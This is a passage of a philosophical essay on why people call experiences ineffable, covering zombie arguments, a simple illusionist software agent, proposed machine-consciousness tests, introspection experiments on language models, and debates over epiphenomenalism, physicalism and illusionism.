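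Mystical experiences are an even harder case for the model. Some are full of visions, but others have almost no content. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) discusses states reached through jhāna, a form of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation, or the drug 5-MeO-DMT. In these states, people may have no thoughts and no sense of their surroundings, only a kind of bare awareness. Brain entropy measures how varied or unpredictable brain activity is. It is high both in these states and during elaborate visions on LSD or psilocybin, so it doesn't track how much an experience contains. This finding doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, because brain entropy isn't the same as H(S) in the model. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* proposes that the complexity of the brain's predictive model of the world is a better guide to richness.

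A state with almost no content, though, should be easy to report in full. "I was aware, and there was nothing else" takes a few seconds to say. Yet contemplatives have long described such states as beyond words. Too much detail can't be the reason, at least while the state lasts. The reason might be that most listeners have never been in a state like that. The experience may also matter so much to the person that such a flat sentence seems inadequate.

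People's desire to be understood fits these reports better than the amount of information lost in describing an experience. A new parent who tells a friend the baby's weight wants the friend to understand how much the birth matters, and a friend who replies "Three and a half kilos, that's a good weight" hasn't understood that. William James's mystics likewise kept writing about visions they called indescribable. They would have had less reason to keep trying if lost information were the only problem.

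## Would a being or a program without qualia say the same things?

Something without experiences could still have a poor memory for shades, hidden structure and the wish to be understood. If it would also say that the taste of coffee is impossible to describe, qualia aren't needed to explain why people say so.

Zombies would certainly call their experiences ineffable, but only because philosophers define them as physical duplicates of people. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a duplicate could lack experience.

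### Yudkowsky and Chalmers

When people attend to their own awareness, the voice in their head soon says something like "I am aware of my awareness", and they can then say it aloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) that awareness has at least one effect other people can hear, and he would expect these remarks to stop if the awareness vanished. He compares those who think consciousness does nothing to someone who receives a black box from aliens, finds that it doesn't boil water or turn lead into gold, and decides it has no effects at all, forgetting that they can see it.

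In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008), Yudkowsky assumes that whatever "consciousness" refers to is, among other things, what causes people to talk about an inner listener. He doesn't think that talking about consciousness is the same as having it. A chatbot could produce similar talk for another reason.

Chalmers accepts that his zombie twin would talk. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, the twin writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness and claims to especially love deep greens and purples. Chalmers concludes, as he did about Zombie Dave, that whatever explains the twin's claims also explains his own. Yudkowsky calls this "the largest bullet ever bitten in the history of time".

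Chalmers replied online that Yudkowsky had attacked the wrong claim. Chalmers holds that zombies are logically possible, but he doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effect on the brain. Zombies could be logically possible even if epiphenomenalism is false. Suppose that physics describes only how things move and that experience is part of what moves them. A zombie world would then have the same movements with a different cause, just as an electric motor can replace the spring that turns a clock's hands.

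Philosophers disagree about whether there could be zombies, which are exact duplicates of us without experience. In a survey that Chalmers cites, 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, 23% that they are possible and 16% that they are inconceivable. But both sides agree that an exact duplicate would say the same things we do. Their dispute doesn't tell us what a being with human abilities but no experience would say if we don't assume that its brain is identical to ours.

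### Alexander's zombies

Scott Alexander tries to work this out in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*. He doubts Yudkowsky's premise that beings without qualia would be so unlikely to talk about them. To test it, he imagines zombies that can do whatever people can do but have no experience, and he doesn't assume that they claim to have any. He then argues that they would claim it anyway:

1. The zombies can report only some of what goes on in their heads. If a sign reads "Paris in the the springtime", they may report one "the", because the part that talks receives the corrected sentence and not the raw letters.
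2. A zombie looks at a rose and calls it red. Someone asks how it knows. It can't mention the light-sensitive molecules in its eyes, since it may belong to a tribe that has never heard of the brain.
3. It can't say that its mouth just moved, either. People can tell a deliberate action from a spasm, so the zombie can too.
4. It has to say something like "I received some visual information, examined it and found that the rose was red."
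5. This information can't be a sentence, because the zombie can also draw the rose with its petals in the right places. It must be more like a picture on a grid.
6. The colours on the grid can't be code numbers that the zombie has to interpret. People who saw a small grid of such numbers for a tenth of a second couldn't say what it showed, yet they can take in a whole scene in that time.
7. Each point must therefore convey its colour at once, with nothing to work out. A zombie that reported this would speak of an "irreducible sudden intuitive sense" of red, and Alexander asks how that differs from talking about the mysterious redness of red.

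If the argument works, it explains two kinds of ineffability report. The zombie would say that the rose is too detailed for words and that its redness is too simple to describe. A zombie that had never seen colours presumably couldn't learn the code for red from a conversation, though Alexander doesn't discuss this. The seven steps give no reason to expect a zombie parent to be speechless at the birth of a child.

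Step 6 is weaker than it looks. People are slow to read a grid of numbers because they have to recognise the digits and remember which colours they stand for. A phone also stores each point of a photograph as numbers, yet it can find the red areas almost instantly. So speed doesn't show that colours reach the zombie's reporting system in some special form. Alexander could drop this step and say, like Drescher, that the reporting system receives a label for the colour but not the numbers behind it.

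He also makes a slip in wording when he says that the colour code must produce "an immediate experience of color", because his zombies don't have experiences. He could replace "experience" with "judgement". A believer in qualia will then ask why a being that merely judges the rose to be red would talk about a sense of redness.

One of Alexander's readers made a similar point. The reader agreed with the rest of the essay but suspected that the zombies would describe the rose without dwelling on their own experience. "I can see it" is a good answer to "How do you know it's red?", and most people give it.

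Alexander therefore needs a reason for the zombie to start talking about itself. Chalmers offers one with the example of a computer that reports a green object. If someone asks why, the computer can answer that it is representing a green object. If they ask how it knows that, it has nothing to add, because it has no access to the mechanism. A system that needs reasons for its claims would naturally treat its own state as basic evidence. Another of Alexander's readers suggested that conversation creates the same need, because anyone may keep asking "How do you know?" People then need claims that end the questioning, such as "It looks red to me", which is hard to challenge. But "I just believe it" can also end an argument, and few people think their beliefs are ineffable.

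Other readers thought of Dennett's "zimbo", a zombie that can form beliefs about its own beliefs. A zimbo could answer questions about what it was like to answer the previous question, and it would think it had qualia. Dennett invented it to challenge believers in zombies. If they agree that a zimbo is conscious, then some zombies are conscious. If they don't, he thinks what they mean by "consciousness" has little to do with anything familiar.

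Alexander finds his own argument confusing. He still feels that his zombies aren't really experiencing the redness of red, but he can't say what they are doing instead, beyond using a code that makes them describe it exactly as people do. He isn't sure which theory the argument helps. Epiphenomenalists can welcome an explanation of the reports that leaves out experience, though it then seems to be a coincidence that those reports are true. He thinks the argument may help illusionists most, but says they still haven't explained why people so obviously have experiences, or why there seems to be someone there to appreciate them.

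### A program that can't say which red it saw

In 2017, the programmer Buck Shlegeris built a small software agent that says a few of the things people say about experience. Luke Muehlhauser describes it in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (2017), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

The user can tell the agent that it has "experienced" a colour, given as a number from 0 to 255, or ask it a question. The agent stores the colours in order. To answer a question, it passes a set of rules to Z3, a program that works out what follows from them. The rules include the differences between the stored colours but not the colours themselves.

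Suppose a user enters 20, which stands for red, followed by 35 and 160. The differences from the first colour are

|20 − 35| = 15 and |20 − 160| = 140

so the agent says that the first colour is more like the second than the third. Asked whether the first colour is 20, it answers that it doesn't know. The number is in its memory, but its reasoning system can't use it. The agent nevertheless concludes that each colour has some definite value of its own.

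It also concludes that two agents could have inverted colours. As with the program based on Drescher's idea, an inversion would leave the differences between colours unchanged. Sample output that Shlegeris published under the same title as the report includes a question about whether two agents, Bob and Jane, have the same qualia for every colour. The agent replies, "Both that statement and its negation are possible."

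Finally, the agent denies that anyone can be mistaken about their own experience. Shlegeris took the reasoning from Kammerer, who suggests that people have a built-in theory of illusions. In this theory, someone who has an illusion of a cat is in the same mental state as someone who really sees one, but there is no cat. An illusion of pain would then put a person in the same mental state as real pain. But anyone in that state *is* in pain, so the pain would be both present and absent. The agent concludes that such illusions are impossible.

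These answers have the same logical form as some human judgements, but they don't sound much like them. Someone looking at a tomato feels that they know exactly what its red is like, which is different from saying "I don't know" about the capital of Mongolia. The agent's answers don't come from failed attempts to describe a colour, because it never tries to describe one. It doesn't raise the subject of experience unless a user does. Shlegeris also wrote the rules himself, so the agent can show what follows from them but not why a mind would come to have them.

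Some human attitudes proved impossible to express in the kind of logic Z3 uses. People tend to assume that everyone sees colours as they do, then hear that someone else's colours might be inverted and realise they can't rule this out. Shlegeris couldn't give the agent a belief like this, which it would hold by default and give up after hearing an argument. He would also have liked the agent to prove that no series of questions could reveal whether two agents had the same qualia.

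Muehlhauser hoped that programmers could keep adding mechanisms until researchers struggled to name any feature of consciousness that the agent lacked. He guessed that about a fifth of attempts to program a mechanism would teach them something interesting about that mechanism, but he lowered this estimate after trying a few. He also realised that a program with ten mechanisms would take so long to explain that hardly anyone would read the explanation. Open Philanthropy decided not to continue the work.

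### Tests for puzzled machines

Several researchers have suggested that what a machine says about experience could help show whether it has any. Chalmers mentions Aaron Sloman's "demanding new Turing test for robot philosophers" from 2007, Argonov's "non-Turing test" from 2014, and Schneider and Turner's "artificial consciousness test" from 2017. The rough idea is that if a machine behaves as if consciousness puzzles it, this is a reason to think it is conscious. The puzzlement has to be the machine's own, not someone else's that it relays, as a radio does when it broadcasts a philosophy lecture.

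How strong a reason this is depends on how often machines without experience would behave in the same way. If C means that the machine is conscious and R that it seems puzzled, then by Bayes' theorem

P(C|R) / P(not C|R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R|C) / P(R|not C)]

Suppose you start by giving the machine a 10% chance of being conscious, which is odds of 1 to 9, and you expect 90% of conscious machines to seem puzzled. If only 3% of unconscious machines would seem puzzled, then a puzzled response multiplies the odds by 90/3, or 30. That raises them to 30 to 9, a chance of about 77%. If 90% of unconscious machines would seem puzzled too, the response multiplies the odds by 1 and the chance stays at 10%.

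We would learn little from these tests if Alexander is right that beings without experience would talk about it anyway. Chalmers argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled by this. He concluded that a convincing theory of consciousness must allow machines to be conscious. But if intelligence is enough to make a machine puzzled, its puzzlement could be evidence only of intelligence, and we would need some other reason to think it was conscious.

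By 2018, Chalmers was cautious about the tests. Shlegeris's agent reproduces some aspects of what people say, but it is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious. Chalmers thinks that if more sophisticated programs continue this pattern, we should probably be wary of treating such reports as evidence of consciousness.

A defender of the tests can reply that Shlegeris designed the agent to give these answers. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008). He imagines a giant table that lists a reply to everything anyone might say. A machine could produce remarks about the smell of coffee by looking up each reply, but someone had to choose the replies. If they did so by working out what a particular person would say, the remarks come from that person, just as the voice on a phone comes from the caller. Yudkowsky would say the same of a program that someone wrote to sound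 like a confused philosopher. A fair test would therefore have to exclude machines that got their remarks about experience from people.

### Language models

That rules out ordinary language models, which learn to write by predicting text, much of it by people. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a similar case, in which an AI is given a thousand amateurs' conversations about consciousness and produces remarks about as sensible as theirs. In *Zombies Redacted* (2016), he compares this to playing a video of Chalmers. If a language model says that the smell of coffee is indescribable, it may just be continuing a sentence the way people usually do.

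This doesn't show that language models have no experiences. Finding a model that denied having any wouldn't help settle the question either, because developers also train models in how to answer questions about themselves. Researchers could try training a model on text that never mentions experience, but they would have to remove a lot of ordinary writing, including most novels and many reviews and emails.

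People also learn to say "I can't describe it" from other people, but they usually say it when something has happened to them, such as smelling coffee. To find out whether anything comparable is true of a language model, researchers need to know what happens inside it when it answers.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by altering models' internal states. One experiment went as follows:

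1. Record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processes text in capital letters. Subtract its activations for a comparison text, leaving a pattern that stands for capitals.
2. Tell the model that an experimenter may inject a "thought" into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations in some trials but not in others.

In one trial with the pattern injected, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it had noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before writing anything that could have revealed the answer. Without the pattern, it reported detecting nothing. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in the study, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the right layer and strength.

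In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word. So it seems to have relied on its earlier internal state to judge whether the word was its own, and altering that state could mislead it.

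Lindsey required a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it described, and to come from inside the model rather than from reading its own output. The model also had to represent the fact that it was in that state before reporting it, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Opus 4.1 called the injected thought "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. Lindsey doesn't try to settle whether models have subjective experience.

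These experiments measured whether models could identify a state, not whether they would call one indescribable. Researchers could adapt them by injecting a pattern that doesn't match any word. If a model said "There's something there, but I can't describe it" much more often with the pattern than without it, its training text wouldn't fully explain the report. The model would be detecting a state and failing to describe it, which is what the pure-qualia account says the brain does with qualia. But researchers could explain the report without assuming that the state was a quale.

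### From programs to people

No one has produced a being that certainly lacks qualia and talks about experience as fully as people do. Shlegeris's agent is a good candidate for lacking them, but it says very little. Language models can say almost anything a person would, but they learned it from people and may or may not have experiences.

Still, the agent shows that a system can compare colours and treat each as having a definite character, yet be unable to say what that character is, simply because its reasoning has limited access to its memory. Defenders of the pure-qualia account therefore can't argue that only ineffable qualia could produce this combination.

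Even if a program without qualia made the same reports as people, people might make them for a different reason. To extend the explanation of the program's reports to people, neuroscientists would have to show that the parts of the brain that produce speech have similarly limited access to information about colours and smells.

Chalmers's zombie twin avoids this difficulty, because whatever makes the twin talk is also at work in Chalmers. But the example will persuade only those who think that such a twin could exist. Someone like Pessoa, who holds that qualia are physical properties of brain tissue, will say that an exact duplicate of Chalmers would have qualia too. They can also accept that Shlegeris's agent has no qualia and say that human brains arrive at "I can't describe it" in a different way. They would then have to find out how human brains do so and what qualia contribute.

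## Do qualia cause the reports, and does it matter if they do not?

People who believe in qualia disagree about whether the experience of smelling coffee helps cause someone to say "I can't describe it". Epiphenomenalists think the experience has no effect on what anyone says. Interactionists think it is non-physical but acts on the brain. Many physicalists think it is a brain state, and some philosophers think it produces the effects that physicists describe in equations. All of them face a puzzle that Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, called the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

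### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

Someone who looks at a tomato may judge that it is red. They may also make judgements about experience, and one of Chalmers's examples is "Conscious experience is ineffable". It doesn't trouble him that scientists could explain the judgement about the tomato without mentioning experience. But he thinks they could explain the judgements about experience in the same way, and he finds this much stranger. The paradox comes from four claims, all of which he considers probably true:

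1. Physical events never need a non-physical cause.
2. The physical facts settle what people say and judge about consciousness. (He counts as a judgement whatever disposes a person to speak and act in certain ways.)
3. The physical facts don't settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. People know that they are conscious.

If claims 1 and 2 are true, there is a physical explanation of why someone says "I can't describe it". If claim 3 is also true, that explanation neither refers to experience nor implies that there is any, so experience seems irrelevant to it. This fits badly with claim 4, because the things people know about usually help explain why people believe in them. Stars, for example, help explain why people believe in stars.

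An explanation can leave a fact unmentioned without making it irrelevant. Suppose a psychologist explains a man's interest in dating by saying that he is male and unmarried. This doesn't mention that he is a bachelor, but it covers that fact, because a bachelor is an unmarried man. Chalmers thinks that a full account of a person's neurons would similarly include memory, but he denies that it would include experience.

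### True reports by luck

Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain causes both the quale and the report, and that the quale has no effect on the report. If they are right, the quale doesn't explain why someone calls a smell ineffable. The person would have said the same thing if the smell had been easy to describe, or if there had been no experience of it, so if the report is true, it is true by coincidence.

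An epiphenomenalist can answer that laws of nature connect brain states with qualia, so the match is reliable. But Chalmers points out that we then seem lucky to have the laws we do. Different laws might have given people pleasure whenever their brains made them complain of pain. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, formulates the problem differently and considers, as one possible response, the view that consciousness is an illusion.

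Memory raises a related difficulty, because people who take psilocybin rate the ineffability of their experience from memory. If experiences have no effects, the experience itself left no trace in their brains. Chalmers replies that the brain state behind the experience did leave a trace. A person who formed a true belief about the experience at the time can still hold that belief later, and he thinks this is enough for memory. If critics insist that remembering an experience requires being affected by it, he is willing to say that people only "pseudo-remember" their experiences. This may save the ordinary idea of memory, but the psilocybin ratings would still be caused by brain states, not by qualia.

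### Elitzur's argument from bafflement

If interactionism is true, qualia could cause the reports. The smell of coffee would change what happens in the brain, and the person would speak as a result. But something physical would then have to happen in the brain that earlier physical events didn't fully determine, and no one has found an event of that kind that qualia helped cause. Elitzur, a physicist and self-described reluctant dualist, argues in *Consciousness Makes a Difference* that people provide evidence of such an effect whenever they discuss qualia.

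Elitzur uses "percept" for everything that happens in the brain when someone perceives something. He admits that percepts seem to explain most behaviour. If Alice kisses Bob, her brain's response to him seems to be enough, and the felt quality of her love appears to do nothing. But suppose that Alice and Bob separate, and Alice starts to wonder why sadness feels like anything. She reads neuroscience, goes to conferences and writes a paper about it. Elitzur's argument can be put in five steps:

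1. People say they are baffled that qualia are different from anything in the brain.
2. Saying so is a physical event.
3. Either qualia cause people to say it, or people say it because they misperceive their own percepts.
4. No misperception could produce this bafflement.
5. Therefore, qualia cause a physical event.

Most critics will reject step 4. Elitzur supports it by imagining "Charmless", a duplicate of Chalmers without qualia. Chalmers thinks his duplicate would be baffled too, because it has direct access to what it perceives and can't see how this relates to its circuits. Elitzur replies that Chalmers can imagine a duplicate of himself without qualia. Charmless, however, can't imagine a duplicate of itself without direct access, because by the laws of physics any duplicate would have it. He concludes that the two are baffled by different things, and that an explanation of Charmless's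 bafflement wouldn't explain Chalmers's.

This confuses what the laws of physics guarantee with what someone can imagine. A reader who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can easily imagine Twain at a party that Clemens missed. Similarly, if Charmless doesn't know which of its circuits provide the direct access, it can imagine a duplicate that has the circuits but not the access. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* also challenges step 4, arguing that the puzzle arises from a particular method the brain uses to process sensory input, and that beings that used this method would be puzzled about consciousness even in a purely physical world.

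Elitzur argues that if dualists are mistaken, their brains should contain the neural correlate of a false belief. He predicts that neuroscientists won't find one, and he thinks they could test this. But there is little reason to expect false beliefs to look different from true ones in the brain. Someone's belief that a shop is open can become false when the shopkeeper locks the door, without any change in that person's brain state.

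He also proposes a test for machines. Experimenters would build a computer as intelligent as a person, without programming it to express bafflement, and ask it "What is red?" A machine without qualia might describe wavelengths and its own sensors. If it added that it could not communicate something about its experience of red, Elitzur would conclude that it had qualia. But a machine whose speech system received only a label for red, as in the program based on Drescher's idea, might say much the same because it lacked access to its own colour codes.

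Elitzur thinks qualia could affect behaviour only if some conservation laws, such as the conservation of energy, were wrong, which he acknowledges would be a major change to physics. Others have hoped that qualia could influence random quantum events in the brain without breaking any laws. Elitzur objects that if the influence is random, it can't explain why people behave consistently. If it is systematic, he thinks qualia must use energy to interfere with the brain's random processes, which would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Chalmers has a different worry about theories that connect consciousness with the selection of one quantum outcome from many. The person may say "I am conscious" in many of the outcomes that weren't selected, so the selection doesn't seem to explain the words.

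Even if qualia do act on the brain, it isn't clear why the smell of coffee would make someone say "I can't describe it" rather than "It smells lovely". Elitzur suggests that evolution could make use of the effects of qualia, for example if the feeling of fear makes a rabbit run slightly faster. It is harder to see what people would gain from finding fear indescribable.

### If the quale is a brain state

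Physicalists who identify qualia with brain states can say that qualia cause the reports without positing any new physics. If the smell of coffee is a pattern of brain activity, and that pattern causes the report, then the smell causes the report. On this view, it is also no coincidence that people have the qualia they report, because those qualia cause the reports.

Calling the pattern a quale may not add anything to the explanation. A neuroscientist could explain how the pattern affects memory and speech, and why the search for words fails, without knowing that the pattern is an experience. Chalmers therefore argues that, on this view, experience might cause what people say and still be irrelevant to explaining it. He thinks experience could be relevant only if it were conceptually connected to the brain state, as being a bachelor is to being an unmarried man.

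That may be too strict. Suppose the police know how a burglar opened a safe, and then discover that the burglar is the night watchman. The two descriptions have no conceptual connection, but the discovery explains why the watchman knows so much about the burglary. Similarly, qualia being identical to brain states could explain why people's reports match their experiences, even if it doesn't explain why they make the reports. Papineau, who defends this kind of physicalism, complains that Chalmers's objections to it rely too heavily on the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts.

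However, a physicalist who takes this view will find it hard to say that qualia are ineffable *by nature*, because neuroscientists could in principle describe the brain state completely. Their description wouldn't give a reader the experience, but physicalists usually explain that by how people form concepts or acquire abilities, as in the case of Mary.

### If experience does the work behind physics

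Physicists can describe how an electron moves and what it attracts or repels, but their equations don't describe what it is apart from what it does. Russellian monists, named after the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggest that this hidden nature is experience, or something simpler that experience is made from. In their view, when one particle repels another, this hidden nature does the repelling.

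Chalmers calls the more general view, that consciousness carries out the processes that lead people to talk about it, "realizationism". A programmer can explain what a program prints without mentioning silicon, even though silicon chips run the program in most computers. Similarly, in the version of realizationism that attracts Chalmers, experience carries out the process by which the brain makes information available for reasoning and speech. The smell of coffee would then cause the words people use to describe it, and the physical description of how the brain produces those words would be correct but incomplete.

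The comparison also shows the weakness of this view. The program would print the same sentence on a chip made of another material, so the silicon doesn't explain why it prints *that* sentence. Chalmers accepts that people can easily come to feel that the structure explains everything and that experience is a "fortunate and optional extra". Those who think that particles have tiny experiences must also explain how these combine into a person's experience, and how that experience leads the person to talk about it.

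The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that experiences are by their nature powers to bring things about, and in a strong version of the view, nothing else could play the same role. This is plausible for pain, since it is hard to imagine agony that didn't make people want it to stop. But the smell of coffee doesn't seem to compel people to do anything in particular, including to say that it can't be described.

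### The debunking argument

If experience has nothing to do with why people believe in it, perhaps they shouldn't believe in it. Chalmers, who rejects this conclusion, states the argument for it as follows:

1. What people believe about consciousness has a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. Beliefs about consciousness that have an explanation of this kind are unjustified.
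3. So people are not justified in believing what they do about consciousness.

People have used similar arguments against religion. If upbringing and insecurity explain why people believe in gods, whether or not any gods exist, the belief is poor evidence for gods. In 1996, Chalmers called this line of thought the most powerful argument for a reductive view of consciousness or for denying that consciousness exists, but he thought the comparison with religion failed. He said that people arguably came to believe in gods to explain other things, such as the apparent design of nature, whereas pain is itself one of the things they want explained.

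Ineffability is harder to classify. Someone trying to describe coffee notices that they can't find the words. The claim that no one could ever describe it goes further, and is more like a theory about why they can't. The debunking argument may therefore be stronger against the belief that experiences are ineffable than against the belief that experiences exist. Chalmers gives three replies to the argument, each of which can also be applied to ineffability.

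**Experience is part of the belief.** When someone sniffs coffee and thinks "I am smelling *this*", the smell may be part of the thought. If so, an explanation that left out the smell could explain the sounds the person makes when reporting the belief, but not the belief itself. This reply gives experience a role in the belief but doesn't explain the sounds, and Chalmers himself found it puzzling that consciousness should be irrelevant to those. It also doesn't help much with ineffability, because even if the smell is part of the thought "*this* can't be described", it supplies only what "this" refers to and doesn't explain why the person thinks it can't be described.

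**Acquaintance justifies the belief.** Chalmers argues that people know their experiences differently from how they know about chairs. A chair causes someone's belief in it through light and the eyes, and the person can never be certain that this chain of causes exists. A brain in a vat could have the same experiences with no chair there. But skeptical stories like this always keep the victim's experiences the same. No one worries that they might be seeing bright flashing lights and hearing a deafening noise right now without knowing it. Chalmers concludes that an experience is itself part of a person's evidence, and that having it gives them "acquaintance" with it. His zombie twin has the same brain and makes the same claims, but lacks this evidence. Chalmers answers "So what?" to the objection that he would have believed in his experiences even without having any.

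Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, also appeals to acquaintance to solve the paradox. Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, argues that if the facts about people's qualia don't depend on what they believe about them, people could always be wrong about their own qualia, and believers in qualia need to explain how. Chalmers does allow for mistakes, for instance when someone is distracted.

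If he is right about acquaintance, smelling coffee would justify a person in believing that coffee smells like *this*, but not that every description in every possible language must fail. Someone who hears a plucked guitar string is acquainted with the sound, but if they call it indescribable, a friend can prove them wrong by teaching them to hear the overtones. To justify the general claim, people would need another argument, such as the one about Mary.

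**"Independent" has several meanings.** A neuroscientist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing only the person's brain, without mentioning the table. The same brain activity could also occur in a hallucination. Nobody thinks this discredits beliefs about tables, because tables normally cause them. Chalmers says an explanation would discredit beliefs about consciousness only if it were independent in a stronger sense, where consciousness neither causes the process that leads to the beliefs nor is part of it.

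This is a good reply for anyone who thinks that experience is a brain state, acts on the brain or underlies the causes that physics describes. It doesn't help epiphenomenalists, who accept that experience has no effects. Anyone who uses it to explain why people call their experiences ineffable also needs to show that the impossibility of describing an experience, and not just the experience itself, helps cause those reports. None of these positions explains how it could.

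Chalmers thinks any of the three replies can block the argument, but he still finds the situation uncomfortable. A revised argument concerns people's dispositions to make claims about consciousness instead of their beliefs, and the question is whether it is a coincidence that those claims are true. The first two replies don't apply to it, because it isn't about justification or what beliefs are made of. To answer it, a believer in qualia has to connect experience closely with the process that produces the claims.

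### Illusionism

Illusionists such as Keith Frankish, Daniel Dennett and François Kammerer accept that people's beliefs about qualia have an explanation in which qualia play no part, and they conclude that there are no qualia. *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to critics, reports that Dennett considers illusionism the default theory of consciousness. For someone who takes this view, the words "I can't describe it" have a cause like any other words, and there is no need to ask how they came to match a quale. The positions compare as follows:

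| Position | What causes the words "I can't describe it" | What would make them true |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | A brain state that also produces a quale | The quale, which had no part in causing them |
| Interactionism | A non-physical quale that acts on the brain | The same quale |
| Identity | A brain state that is the quale | The same brain state, if descriptions can't convey what it is like |
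| Realizationism | A quale doing work that physics describes only by its structure | The same quale |
| Illusionism | A brain process that misrepresents other brain states | Nothing, if they are about a quale; the speaker's lack of words, if they are only about that |

Some philosophers think illusionism contradicts itself. Maung quotes William Seager's version of the objection: if consciousness is an illusion, it only seems to exist, but seeming is a state of consciousness, so consciousness exists. Illusionists answer that "seem" doesn't have to refer to an experience. For example, it may seem incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe, but here "seem" refers to a judgement about a fact. Kammerer suggests defining an appearance as a momentary disposition to believe something, which persists whatever else the person thinks. On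 this definition, people can seem to have qualia without having any experience of seeming.

Maung replies that explaining a judgement doesn't prove it false, and that experience can exist without any judgement about it. A newborn baby is conscious but presumably makes no judgement about being conscious. If the light on a white box slowly turns red, an adult watching it may keep judging that the box is white, although its appearance changes. These examples will convince people who already believe in experience, but an illusionist can say that the baby's and the adult's brains register and respond to things, and deny that there is anything more. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, likewise argues that illusionism is harder to refute than most of its opponents suppose.

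The bigger difficulty for illusionists is that hardly anyone can believe them. People who learn that a stick in water is straight accept it at once, even though it still looks bent, but people with toothache don't accept that their pain is an illusion. Kammerer calls the task of explaining this resistance the "illusion meta-problem". He suggests that people have a built-in theory of illusions that rules out an illusion of pain, an idea Shlegeris programmed into his agent. To confirm Kammerer's explanation, psychologists would have to show that people who have never studied philosophy rely on such a theory.

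Chalmers argues that people obviously feel pain, and illusionists reply that their theory predicts he will find this obvious. He agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not his finding it obvious. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) maintains that Chalmers's argument fails because its proponents can't show that its main premise has the support it needs. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) adds the practical objection that illusionism undermines illusionists' own moral concerns. If no one has ever felt pain, it is hard to say what is wrong with cruelty. This objection may make people reluctant to accept illusionism, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false. Chalmers admits that neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge that its position is absurd.

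People can also reject this form of illusionism and accept a weaker one, which says that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. Chalmers thinks some version of this is almost certainly true. For example, he thinks it is an illusion that people see their whole field of view in full detail. He lists ineffability among the properties that a weak illusionist might deny. A patient with toothache would protest if a dentist denied the pain, but might well agree that "a dull throb on the lower left that gets sharper with cold water" described it exactly.
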